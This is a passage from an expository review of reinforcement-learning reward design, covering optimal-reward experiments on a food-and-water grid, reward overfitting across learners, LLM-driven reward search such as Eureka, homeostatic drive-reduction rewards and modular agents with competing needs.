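The original grid was six squares by six, with walls dividing it into four connected areas. Food and water lay in two randomly chosen corners and stayed there for the agent's 75,000-step life. Eating and thirst followed the rules already described, and fitness was the number of steps without hunger.

The agent used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the discounted return for each action in each state. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so four numbers defined it. They tried 3,240 combinations of values between −1 and 1 and scored each by its average fitness over many sampled grids, using the step size and exploration rate that worked best for that combination.

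| Situation | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The best reward function gives a hungry agent 0.04 less reward when it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on fitness included some penalty for being thirsty while hungry, and fitness peaked sharply when the penalty was 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agent's thirst quenched far more of the time, but it ate too rarely. The best function also gives a fed agent more reward when it is thirsty than when it is not. This looks odd but probably matters little, because the agent becomes thirsty again on the same step in only about one meal in ten.

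The small negative numbers in the first two rows also matter. In a life without resets, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so a reward of 1 for a meal and 0 otherwise describes the same task as one that gives slightly less than 0 for hunger. Yet the first did very poorly, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the agent's starting estimates, which lay between −0.001 and 0.001, were responsible. With a step size of 0.1, a reward of −0.05 for an action that leaves the agent hungry and thirsty lowers that action's estimate by about 0.005, to below that of every action the agent hasn't tried. The agent then tries something else, and so explores the grid systematically. If the reward for hunger is 0, fruitless actions keep their estimates and the agent goes on repeating whichever one happened to start highest.

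### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

A second experiment shows the same thing more starkly. Singh and colleagues put an agent in a small maze of three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the agent could see it only when standing on it. The agent planned with a learned model that predicted what would happen next from its current observation alone, so it couldn't take account of where it had just looked. When it was rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward found, the agent ate 408.7. That reward put far more weight on actions the agent hadn't taken recently in that spot (0.989) than on eating (0.147).

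The reward for eating was correct, and the agent planned fully at every step. It failed because its model of the world was too simple, and the extra reward compensated for that. An agent that remembered which corridors it had checked would presumably need much less of the extra reward, and might do worse with it.

In another of their tests, food came in closed boxes, but the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function gave a hungry agent slightly more reward for a half-opened box than for the alternatives. The agent therefore practised opening empty boxes, and already knew how to open them when the food arrived. An agent with a fitness-based reward had to start learning then.

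A more cautious way to help a learner is to add a *shaping reward* of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, which speeds up learning without changing which policy is optimal. Singh and colleagues object that its influence fades as the agent learns, so it may be gone by the time conditions change. It also doesn't help a learner that can't reach the optimal policy, like the one in the maze.

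Trying every combination of four numbers is feasible on a grid but not for much larger problems. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) therefore evolved reward functions as small computer programs using PushGP, which varies programs and selects the fittest. Given only hunger and thirst as inputs, the best evolved program beat the best reward from the exhaustive search, because evolution wasn't restricted to a coarse list of values. Adding the agent's position as an input improved the result slightly. Adding two or four random numbers as distractions slowed the search only a little.

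These early results came from one small world, and the evolved programs had to do well only in environments like those they evolved in. The locations of food and water varied between grids, so position could help only through features that all the grids shared, such as the walls. A reward that depends on the walls might well fail where the walls are laid out differently.

### The same reward with a different learner

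Booth and colleagues tested directly how well rewards carry over. They call a reward $r_1$ *overfitted* to a learning context $D_1$, meaning an algorithm, its settings and a task, if some other reward $r_2$ does worse there but better across the wider range of contexts $D$:

$$E_{D_1}[M(r_1)] > E_{D_1}[M(r_2)] \quad\text{but}\quad E_{D}[M(r_1)] < E_{D}[M(r_2)]$$

$M(r)$ is the true score of an agent trained on $r$, which here is the number of steps it spends without hunger. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps each, and repeated this with different discount factors and step sizes. They then retrained agents 1,000 times on the most striking rewards. The table shows the midpoints of the ranges they estimated from those retests. Each reward is written as four values, for hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

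| Reward | Score at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Score at $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5 | 99,000 | 10,000 |
| −0.5, −0.5, −0.1, −0.05 | 9,000 | 96,000 |
| −1, −1, 0, 1 | 60,000 | 99,000 |
| −0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 | 98,000 | 101,000 |

The collapse in the first row occurs because this reward gives a hungry agent −0.05 per step if it is also thirsty and −0.1 if it is not. At $\gamma = 0.5$, staying thirsty forever is worth −0.1 in total. If the food is five steps from the water, drinking and then walking over to eat is worth nearly −0.2, because the meals are too far off to count for much. The agent therefore does best by never drinking. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the meals outweigh the small gain from staying thirsty, and the problem disappears.

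Changing the discount factor could be seen as changing either the learner or the task, since the discount factor helps determine which behaviour is optimal. The step size and the algorithm don't have that effect, but they mattered too. In a smaller test with 107 rewards, one reward averaged 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C. Thirty more training runs gave a smaller but still large gap, roughly 139,000 to 15,000.

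Booth and colleagues also compared whole rankings of rewards, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.04 to 0.12 between different settings of Q-learning, and −0.08 to 0.25 between algorithms. A reward's rank for one learner was therefore almost no help in predicting its rank for another. The true correlations may be somewhat stronger, because each score averaged only ten trainings, and random variation pushes such correlations towards zero.

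The last row of the table is a partial exception. This reward gives the same amount for every meal and the same small penalty otherwise, so it is the true objective with a different scale and a constant added. In the retests it also beat the supposed winner at $\gamma = 0.8$. But when Booth and colleagues raised the step size from 0.05 to 0.25, it fell to about 54,000, while the best reward for that setting reached 77,000. Staying close to the objective seems to have helped, but it didn't make the reward work well in every setting.

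This reward, which was the best at $\gamma = 0.99$, also has no penalty for thirst, whereas every reward that beat pure fitness in the original experiment had one. Both experiments used Q-learning and the same discount factor, but Booth and colleagues divided the agent's life into episodes, fixed the other settings and tried slightly different values. These changes were apparently enough to remove the advantage of rewarding a drink.

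Some advice may still carry over from one learner to another. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, 2022) found that penalising every step leads to faster learning than rewarding the goal, and reports preliminary signs that this holds beyond Q-learning. This result fits the explanation about starting estimates. However, for A2C and a third algorithm, PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain objective with no penalty, the same reward that had done so badly in the original experiment.

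### Thirty experts at work

Booth and colleagues gave 30 participants an hour to train the best agent they could on the grid. Most were doctoral students, and all had used, studied or researched reinforcement learning. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. Of the participants, 97% added extra rewards or penalties to the plain objective, although every available algorithm could learn without them.

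Of the 22 participants whose work allowed the comparison, 15 (68%) overfitted. Each had tried and rejected a reward that beat their final choice by at least 20,000 points with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

This test counts overfitting generously, because a result with any one of the three algorithms is enough to count against the participant. Booth and colleagues also report a stricter version based on the average over all three, by which 11 of 24 (46%) overfitted. Participants also had a reason to overfit, because they could win a bonus if their agent did well with the algorithm and settings they had submitted, and nothing depended on how the reward worked with other algorithms or settings. Overfitting does harm when someone reuses such a reward with another algorithm or uses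 it to compare algorithms.

### How small scores add up to the wrong behaviour

Fifty-three percent of participants wrote rewards that specified the wrong task in some layouts, mostly because they had scored each situation on its own merits. No choice of algorithm would help them. The participant whose reward worked only when food and water were close together had chosen −0.05 for hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for neither. Standing at the water and drinking earns about 0.5 per step. Going back and forth as intended averages about 0.62 when food and water are three steps apart. When they are nine steps apart, the agent spends much more of its time walking and often gets thirsty on the way, so the same scores average about 0.39, less than the agent would earn by staying at the water.

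Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives a simpler case. An agent should reach a goal quickly, and the designer gives it a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. If the agent starts three squares away and goes straight to the goal, it gets a total of 3. If it steps away and back for 100 steps, it gets 50 without ever reaching the goal. A reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal avoids this, because the total is then minus the number of steps taken.

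Suppose a reward function for a self-driving car adds 1 for each of four stretches of progress and subtracts 1 for a crash. A drive that covers all four stretches and then crashes totals 3, while staying parked totals 0. Knox and colleagues checked nine published reward functions for autonomous driving, and seven ranked a drive that crashes halfway above staying parked.

A reward can therefore overfit the conditions it was designed for, just as a policy can overfit its training levels. Changing either the layout or the learner is then a distribution shift, even if the other stays the same. Replacing an agent's algorithm with a better one can thus make its behaviour worse, even when the agent exploits no loophole. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as an adjustable setting of the algorithm. The first version can be used to judge every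 learner, while the second is adjusted for each.

### Letting a machine search for the reward

Automatic search relieves people of the trial and error, but like any optimisation, it can also overfit. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known system that uses a language model, and takes its definition of the problem from Singh and colleagues. The model, GPT-4, reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes 16 reward functions as programs. The system trains an agent on each one and scores the result with a given fitness function. GPT-4 then receives the best program, along with a summary of how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. With five separate searches of five rounds each, the system trains up to 400 agents per task.

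The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. All the agents used PPO, with settings that people had tuned to suit the human rewards, so the comparison if anything favored the experts. But the search selected rewards by how well they worked with PPO in one simulator, and the final scores came from the same algorithm and simulator. The 83% is good evidence that the search finds rewards that suit a particular learner, but it doesn't show how those rewards would do with another. Ma and colleagues note that a reward's effectiveness depends on the algorithm and its settings.

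Later systems change how the search works. *EvoNav* (2026), for robot navigation, has the model combine parts of two successful rewards, such as the collision penalty from one and the progress bonus from the other. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes typical ways that machine-written rewards go wrong and uses measurements from training to flag them during revision.

Training in a wider range of environments addresses the overfitting more directly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reviews DrEureka, a successor that also has the language model set how widely physical properties such as friction vary during training, so that behaviour transfers to a real robot. With DrEureka's own reward but no such variation, the robot walked at 1.21 metres per second. With the variation, its best policy reached 1.83, compared with 1.32 for the human design. According to *Weights or Skills?*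 (2026), another system, Eurekaverse, has the model write increasingly hard training environments, and the parkour skills learned there also transferred to a real robot. In both cases the model can vary only what the simulator allows, so the search still leaves out any object nobody has modelled, such as lava on a map of grass and dirt.

The fitness measure is harder to do without. A numerical score may not cover everything the instructions asked for. On a set of humanoid robot tasks, a version of Eureka that revised its rewards from training statistics alone scored 0.47 for how well the behaviour matched the instructions, as rated by a judging model. A system that also looked at the trained behaviour scored 0.70. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) replaces the numerical score with preferences from a model that can interpret images and compares the trained agents. The resulting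 racing agent performed about as well as the best existing ones. The preferences serve as the fitness measure, so an error in the model's judgement would misdirect the search just as an error in a formula would.

Another way to handle a changing learner is to keep changing the reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a procedure that takes the learning algorithm as an input and redesigns the reward after every policy update. This accounts for changes in the learner, but the procedure also requires a target policy, so somebody must already know what the agent should do, which is often not the case in a new situation.

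A search could also score every candidate reward on several learners and layouts. For the food-and-water grid, with its 12 layouts and the four algorithms that Booth and colleagues used, a search of Eureka's size would need 19,200 trainings instead of 400. That may be feasible for a small grid. Someone would still have to choose the learners and layouts, and decide that meals were the right thing to count.

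## Reward computed from the agent's own needs

Even when rewards are found by automatic search, someone must still decide what counts as success. Homeostatic reinforcement learning offers a general rule for an agent with a body to maintain: reward each outcome by how much closer it brings the body to the condition it needs. Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which dominated psychology in the 1940s and 1950s, was based on a similar idea. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) gave the idea a precise form that a learning algorithm can use.

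### The drive formula

Suppose the body has $N$ internal variables with levels $H = (h_1, \dots, h_N)$, and $h_i^*$ is the set point of variable $i$. The formula for drive is:

$$D(H) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\right)^{1/m}$$

An outcome such as a meal changes the levels by an amount $K$, and its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

$$r(H, K) = D(H) - D(H+K)$$

If an agent has set points of 5 for both food and water, a food level of 1 and a water level of 4, then with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$ its drive is $\sqrt{4^4 + 1^4}$, or about 16.03. One unit of food lowers the drive to 9.06, for a reward of 6.98. One unit of water lowers it only to 16, for a reward of 0.03. Later, when the food level has reached 5 and the water level is still 4, another unit of food raises the drive from 1 to 1.41, for a reward of −0.41, while a unit of water gives a reward of 1. The agent should now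 prefer water, although the items themselves haven't changed. A fixed reward of 1 per item can't produce this reversal.

The exponents strongly affect these numbers. In the table, each bracketed pair gives the food level and then the water level.

| Reward rule | Food at (1, 4) | Water at (1, 4) | Food at (5, 4) | Water at (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per item | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $n=4$, $m=2$ | 6.98 | 0.03 | −0.41 | 1 |
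| $n=2$, $m=2$ | 0.96 | 0.12 | −0.41 | 1 |
| $n=2$, $m=1$ | 7 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents with $n > m > 1$ because the reward then matches several findings about animals. Below the set point, larger portions give more reward, and the same portion gives more when the animal is hungrier. A strong need also lowers the value of anything that serves a different need, so water gives a reward of only 0.03 while the agent is starving. Each extra unit adds less reward than the one before, so the agent avoids gambles. In a simulation with two compartments that supplied the same amount of energy on average, the agent learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

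In the last row of the table, the squared deviations simply add up, so hunger has no effect on the value of water. Several later simulations use this version, so they test the general idea of drive reduction but not the competition between needs that the original exponents produce.

### Why reducing drive keeps the body stable

The main theorem says that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points. To see why, write $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$ and add up the discounted rewards:

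$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

Every drive after the first appears twice on the left. $D_1$, for example, appears as $-D_1$ at the end of the first step and as $+\gamma D_1$ at the start of the second, which leaves $-(1-\gamma)D_1$. The agent cannot control the starting drive $D_0$, so it can increase the total only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives.

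The agent with levels (1, 4) can reach both set points by eating four units and then drinking one, or by drinking first. With $\gamma = 0.9$, eating first has a higher value (14.57) than drinking first (13.22) because it removes the larger deviation sooner. Without discounting, both plans have a value of 16.03. The value then depends only on the first and last drives, so a plan that nearly starved the agent on the way to the set points would have the same value.

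Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards in order to stay healthy. This conclusion depends on the assumption that reward is the *change* in drive. An agent that instead received a penalty equal to its current drive on every step would have a reason to avoid long deviations even without discounting. The two kinds of reward are closely related, as a rearrangement shows:

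$$D_t - D_{t+1} = -(1-\gamma)\,D_{t+1} + (D_t - \gamma D_{t+1})$$

The first term on the right is a penalty for drive. The second is a shaping reward, so it can speed up learning but leaves the best policy unchanged. Yoshida and colleagues also point out the connection to shaping in their review. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several homeostatic rewards on a simulated body and found that the change in drive worked best. Part of that advantage may come from faster learning rather than a better objective.

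The formula also prevents a common exploit. In Knox's example, an agent that received a reward of 1 for each step towards a goal could collect reward forever by stepping away and back. An agent rewarded for reducing drive can't gain by making itself hungry and then eating, because the penalty for getting hungry comes first and the equal reward for eating is discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, raising drive from 0 to 1 and lowering it to 0 on the next step gives a return of −0.01. The total return can also never exceed the starting drive, so the agent gains nothing by eating without limit.

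This protection requires a penalty for getting hungry as well as a reward for eating. Keramati and Gutkin mention several earlier models that multiply the value of food by the level of deprivation. Suppose an agent's body uses one unit of food per step and the agent eats one unit per step. If nothing penalises hunger, the agent does best by remaining hungry, because it earns 4 per step by staying four units below its set point and only 1 per step by staying one unit below.

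### What the agent still has to learn

The original drive-reduction theory had trouble explaining why animals act before a need arises. Combining it with reinforcement learning solves this, because the agent can learn that a cue predicts a later deviation. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared as the animals learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response because warming up early reduced the later drop.

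On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The learned response was now causing the deviation, and it weakened only after several such sessions. A reward based on need correctly penalises the response as soon as conditions change, but the agent still has to unlearn it.

The type of learner also affects how quickly behaviour adjusts when the agent's needs change. A learner that stores a value for each action has to try eating at a given level of hunger, or a similar one, before its estimate reflects that level. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a version that predicts what an action will deliver, then puts that prediction and the agent's current internal levels into the drive formula. Such an agent could value salt correctly the first time it is short of salt, as some animals appear to do.

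An agent also can't safely learn about fatal conditions by experiencing them. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit closer or further away with each action. It stayed within 40 units of the set point for a million trials. Among 100,000 such agents followed for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. An agent that knows nothing is unlikely to take many steps in the same wrong direction, and each one makes it less likely to repeat the mistake. But this protects the agent only because every step is small. If a single poisonous berry can move the agent past the fatal limit, the agent has no chance to learn from a milder deviation first.

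### Simulated bodies

In the 2014 model, the levels change only when something acts on them. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* that an agent could reach its set point once and never need to act again. They therefore gave the agent a body that changes continuously, even at rest. In continuous time, the reward is the rate at which drive falls, and the theorem still holds.

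Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, simulated such an agent in a square containing two resources, with set points of 1 and 2. Too much fatigue forced the agent to rest or sleep. It knew its drive but had to learn how its body and surroundings worked. After about 3,000 steps, neither resource level fell below 1 again, and in runs of up to 14,000 steps both stayed near their set points. This shows that an agent can learn from the reward in a body that constantly uses resources. However, the resources never moved, and the experiment did not compare the agent with one that had a different reward.

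Laurencon and colleagues also describe a direct comparison in the 2021 study of reward definitions, where a simple reward for capturing food did not lead to homeostatic behaviour. The formulas predict this, since an agent that receives a reward of 1 per item has no reason to stop at its set point. The simple reward is also a weak baseline. A harder test would use a fixed reward function that rewards food only when the agent is below its set point, which any designer who knew about the set point could write.

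*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test with a moving body. They trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorised joints in a walled area containing ten red and ten blue balls of food. Each ball added 0.1 to the level of the matching nutrient, and both levels fell by 0.00015 on every step of 0.05 seconds. The set point for each nutrient was 0, and the animal died if either level went below −1 or above 1. Its reward was 100 times the fall in drive, minus small penalties for tilting its body and using its motors. With this reward, it learned to walk, find food and choose the colour it needed.

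Yoshida and colleagues then froze the learned policy and changed the food so that every ball contained the same mixture of the two nutrients, whatever its colour. When the mixture was mostly the red nutrient, the animals consumed more of it than the best compromise between their two needs required. The researchers suggest that animals short of the blue nutrient kept collecting blue balls, as they had learned in training, even though these now contained mostly the red nutrient. If so, this is goal misgeneralisation under a correct reward, as with the coin agent.

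The test may also understate the damage. It lasted 8,000 steps, and an animal that started at its set points and ate nothing would survive for about 6,700. When calculating average intake, Yoshida and colleagues left out animals that died before the test ended. Since the animals could not continue learning, the experiment doesn't show whether the same reward would have corrected the habit over time.

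### Food that keeps moving

Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, more directly tested a change in the location of food. On each step, the agent either rested or looked for food in one of three places. Only one place had food, and looking there succeeded 90% of the time. The food moved about once every 100 steps. The agent's energy fell by 0.05 per step, a meal added 0.12, and the agent died if its energy was 1 unit or more above or below the set point. An agent that searched at random would gain only 0.036 per step from food on average, so it would eventually starve.

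A plain homeostatic agent, which saw only its energy level, failed to survive for long and did well only when the food happened to stay in one place. Yoshida gave another agent a memory and let it also see its previous action. This agent had the same reward but did better than the plain one, particularly when it could see its last four energy levels instead of only the current one. When the food moved, it looked elsewhere until it found the new place. A third agent, which also saw its last reward, learned fastest and soon survived for the full 2,000 steps. Yoshida froze the learned connections during testing, so the agents with a memory adapted by using it, without further training.

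In this experiment, the reward gave the agent an incentive to maintain its energy, but the memory helped it cope with the moving food. A memory would presumably help an agent with a conventional food reward in much the same way. The food also moved during training, so the agent had already learned to deal with this kind of change. The experiment doesn't show how it would respond to an unfamiliar change, such as the food becoming poisonous.

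Other simulations show that simple rewards can produce varied behaviour. Yoshida (2018) derived rewards from a theory of survival, and the agents learned to eat food and avoid poison. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes agents that minimise both their deviations from set points and a penalty for moving. These agents plan ahead when resources are sparse, for example by stocking up. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that a homeostatic agent in Crafter, an open-ended survival game, learned to gather food and water, attack enemies and build shelters.

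The shelters are the most interesting of these results for robustness, because the reward doesn't include them. The agent builds one only because it helps keep its body stable. Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, argue that homeostasis could therefore serve as an objective in open-ended settings, where a designer can't list every task in advance. But an agent that acquires many skills in one game may not keep them when the game changes. Laurencon and colleagues warn that an agent with many internal variables may struggle to learn at all, so some researchers give each drive its own learner.

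### Temperature in a walking robot

Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi as evidence that homeostatic reward can also work on a physical robot. The clearest numbers for a physical robot come from a different approach, in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which addresses motors that overheat when a four-legged robot works hard for a long time. Qian, Wan and colleagues gave the policy the motor temperatures as input and added rewards that discourage it from exceeding the temperature limits. The robot ran for more than 27 minutes, compared with about 7 minutes without the method.

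This is strong evidence that information about the body can be useful, since the robot could adjust its walk before its motors shut down. It is weaker evidence for the drive formula, because Qian and colleagues didn't use it. A designer still decided that motor temperature mattered and wrote a reward rule for it.

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes a similar combination for artificial agents in general:

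$$r_t = r_{\text{task}}(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, c_H(v_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation outside the agent, $a_t$ is its action and $v_t$ lists internal variables such as energy, temperature or strain on the motors. The penalty $c_H$ grows when these variables leave their preferred ranges, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the task. Preferred ranges suit a robot better than exact set points, since a motor may work equally well at many temperatures.

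Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent task success from compensating for severe internal damage, but subtraction alone doesn't guarantee that. If $\lambda = 1$ and the cost of overheating never exceeds 10, a task reward of 11 makes overheating worthwhile. To rule this out, the designer has to let the cost grow without limit or impose a separate constraint that no reward can outweigh.

### A fixed function of a larger state

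Yoshida and colleagues present homeostatic reward as a way for agents to learn without a reward system defined outside their bodies, which is true of artificial agents only in a limited sense. The reward is calculated from the agent's internal variables, but a person chose those variables, their set points, the exponents and the rate at which each level falls. The four-legged animal also had penalties for tilting and effort that served no bodily need. When Yoshida and colleagues raised the weight of the blue nutrient from 1 to 16 times that of the red one, the animals stopped balancing the two and largely ignored their red intake.

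The drive-reduction formula never changes during the agent's life. A meal earns less reward after a large breakfast only because the agent's food level has changed. If the state includes internal levels like this one, drive reduction is an ordinary fixed reward function of the states before and after each action, and context-sensitive rewards are in this sense a kind of fixed reward.

Including the internal levels in the state can still matter a great deal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward function over a given set of states and actions. Consider an agent that alternates between two rooms and can press a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants it to always press the same colour, but doesn't care which. If always pressing red and always pressing blue are both optimal, then both buttons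 must be optimal in each room. Pressing red in one room and blue in the other is therefore also optimal, which the designer didn't want.

The problem disappears if the state also records the last button pressed, because the designer can then reward the agent for pressing the same colour again. Hunger can provide a similar record. If the state contains only the agent's location, eating in a given square earns the same reward however much the agent has already eaten. A food level summarises past meals in a single number, and a fixed reward function can then depend on it. But this benefit comes from the extra variable, which other formulas could use equally well. On the food-and-water grid, where the state already includes hunger and thirst, a hand-written table of rewards could express anything the drive formula can.

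Drive-based reward can fail on that grid in the same way as a hand-written one. In the study by Booth and colleagues, one participant's reward worked only when food and water were close together. Its values were very close to 1 minus a drive in which each unmet need counts for 0.5. By the theorem, rewarding an agent for reducing that drive produces the same best policy as giving it 1 minus its drive on every step. So when food and water are nine steps apart and the discount factor is close to 1, the drive-based agent would also stay at the water and drink forever.

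Counting only hunger would fix this, because minimising drive would then maximise the number of steps without hunger, which is the true objective. But the designer would have to realise that thirst matters on the grid only because it prevents eating. A reward based on everything the body seems to need can therefore be wrong even if each need is real.

The drive formula is more useful when the agent meets something the designer did not foresee, such as the bush of berries. It scores the berries as soon as they change a level in the agent's body. The score is positive if they feed a hungry agent and negative if they push it further from its set points. The designer has to anticipate the kinds of effect that matter, but not every object that could have them. The same rule could penalise lava for raising the robot's temperature, but only once the robot was close enough to get hot.

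Effects on anything other than the listed variables don't change the reward. An agent that measures only its energy is rewarded for eating a berry that slowly damages its liver. The rule also doesn't adapt when the agent's owner decides that some of the food should go to a second agent. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* (2024), Yoshida and Man found that agents rewarded only for meeting their own needs didn't share food, so the researchers had to add a term that linked one agent's state to the other's. Keramati and Gutkin restrict their theory to rewards that correspond to a regulated bodily variable, which leaves out novelty and most social rewards.

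### When taste misjudges food

Digestion takes time, so an animal that waited for its drive to fall would receive the reward long after the meal. Keramati and Gutkin propose that taste and smell supply an immediate estimate $\hat K$ of what the food will do:

$$r(H, \hat K) = D(H) - D(H + \hat K)$$

The body still changes by the true amount $K$. Evolution or earlier experience could have taught the animal which tastes go with which effects.

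An experiment with thirsty animals supports this separation. The animals first learned to peck a green key for water. Then the green key stopped working and a new yellow key delivered water, either into the mouth or straight into the stomach. Animals that received the water by mouth switched to the yellow key and stopped pecking once they had drunk enough. The others never switched, even though the water would have relieved their thirst. The model reproduces both results because water that the animal can't taste has an estimated benefit of zero.

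The estimate is a proxy for the real benefit, and Keramati and Gutkin note that their theorem holds only when the estimate is unbiased. Saccharin, for example, tastes sweet but contains no energy. Suppose an agent with a food level of 1 and a set point of 5 estimates that a sweet mouthful adds one unit. With $n = 2$ and $m = 1$, the agent gets a reward of 7 for the mouthful. Its food level doesn't rise, so it gets at least 7 again for the next one. With real food, it could get at most 16 in total before it was full. The agent can therefore collect far more reward from saccharin while it starves, much like the agent that taps the sensor on the feeder.

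Experience could correct this mistake if the agent compared each food's taste with its later effect on the body. Such learning could also increase the reward for an unfamiliar but nutritious berry, which might be small at first. It would work only if the agent could tell which food had caused the later change, which may be difficult after a mixed meal.

When Keramati and Gutkin simulated overeating, they used a different mechanism. They assumed that very tasty food brings an extra reward $T$ that has nothing to do with need:

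$$r(H, K) = D(H) - D(H+K) + T$$

A hungry simulated agent given ordinary food ($T = 0$) ate until it reached its set point. When given tasty food of the same nutritional value, it ate more and settled above the set point. When both foods were available, it preferred the tasty one and again settled above the set point.

If drive is the squared deviation of a single variable, an extra reward of $T$ for each portion of size $K$ raises the effective set point by $T/(2K)$. With a set point of 5, portions of one unit and $T = 4$, the agent behaves as if its set point were 7. At a level of 6, another portion raises the drive from 1 to 4, but the extra reward of 4 brings the total to +1, so the agent eats. At 7, another portion would earn −1, so the agent stops. The shift is larger when each portion contains less nutrition, because the agent collects the extra reward more often for the same amount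 of nutrition.

Better knowledge of the food would not prevent this overeating, because the simulated agent already uses the true nutritional value $K$. It eats past its set point because the reward favours doing so.

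## Several goals kept in balance

Hunger and thirst often call for different actions, and an agent with one body can take only one at a time. The drive formula deals with this before any learning by merging all the needs into a single number for one learner to maximise. A designer can instead give each need its own learner and combine their estimates only when the agent has to act.

### Adding up values instead of rewards

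Suppose an agent stands at a junction with food to the left and water to the right. One learner gets reward only for food and the other only for water. Each learns its own value $Q_i(a)$ for every action $a$. The agent adds these values and takes the action with the highest total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i Q_i(a)$$

| | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| Food learner | 6 | 2 |
| Water learner | 1 | 4 |
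| Sum | 7 | 6 |

The agent goes left. Once it has eaten, the food learner's values might fall to 1.5 and 1 while the water learner's stay the same. The sums are then 2.5 and 5, so the agent goes right. A simple vote would have tied both times, because each learner favours its own side, but the sum also depends on how strongly each learner favours its side.

If both learners estimated the value of the agent's actual behaviour, their estimates would add up to the value a single learner would give to the combined reward. In ordinary Q-learning, each learner instead calculates its values as if the agent's later actions will be the best ones for that learner's own reward. For example, suppose the agent is between two one-way doors, with food worth 10 behind the left door and water worth 10 behind the right, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The food learner values the left door at 10, the right door at 0 and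 waiting at 9, because it calculates the value of waiting as if the agent will go left on the next step. The water learner's values are 0, 10 and 9. Waiting scores 18 in total and each door scores 10, so the agent waits forever. With a single learner for both rewards, waiting would be worth 9 and each door 10, so the agent would go through a door.

Even with separate learners, the designer still has to choose the weights. If the food rewards were ten times larger, the food learner would dominate nearly every sum.

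### Four needs, one learner or four

In practice the simple sum can work well. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests it in a grid world with four resources, each concentrated around a different spot. The agent saw the three-by-three block of squares around it and its own four internal levels. Each level had a set point of 5, started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step. An agent that stayed beside one resource would satisfy one need while its other three levels kept falling. The agent had to learn as it went, over a single life of 30,000 steps.

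The *monolithic* agent used one neural network to estimate action values and received the fall in total drive as its reward. The *modular* agent had four smaller networks, each rewarded for the fall in one drive, and summed their action values. Both agents had about 1.09 million trainable parameters. Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor that worked best for the monolithic agent and used it for both.

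The agents differed first in how much random exploration they needed. Both began by acting entirely at random and ended with 1% random actions, and the researchers varied the length of this transition from 1 step to 10,000. The monolithic agent did better with longer transitions. The modular agent did about equally well with any length, and even with almost no random actions it matched or beat the best monolithic agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need provides exploration for the others. When hunger is strongest, the agent heads for food, and on the way the water module learns about places that thirst alone would never have led the agent to.

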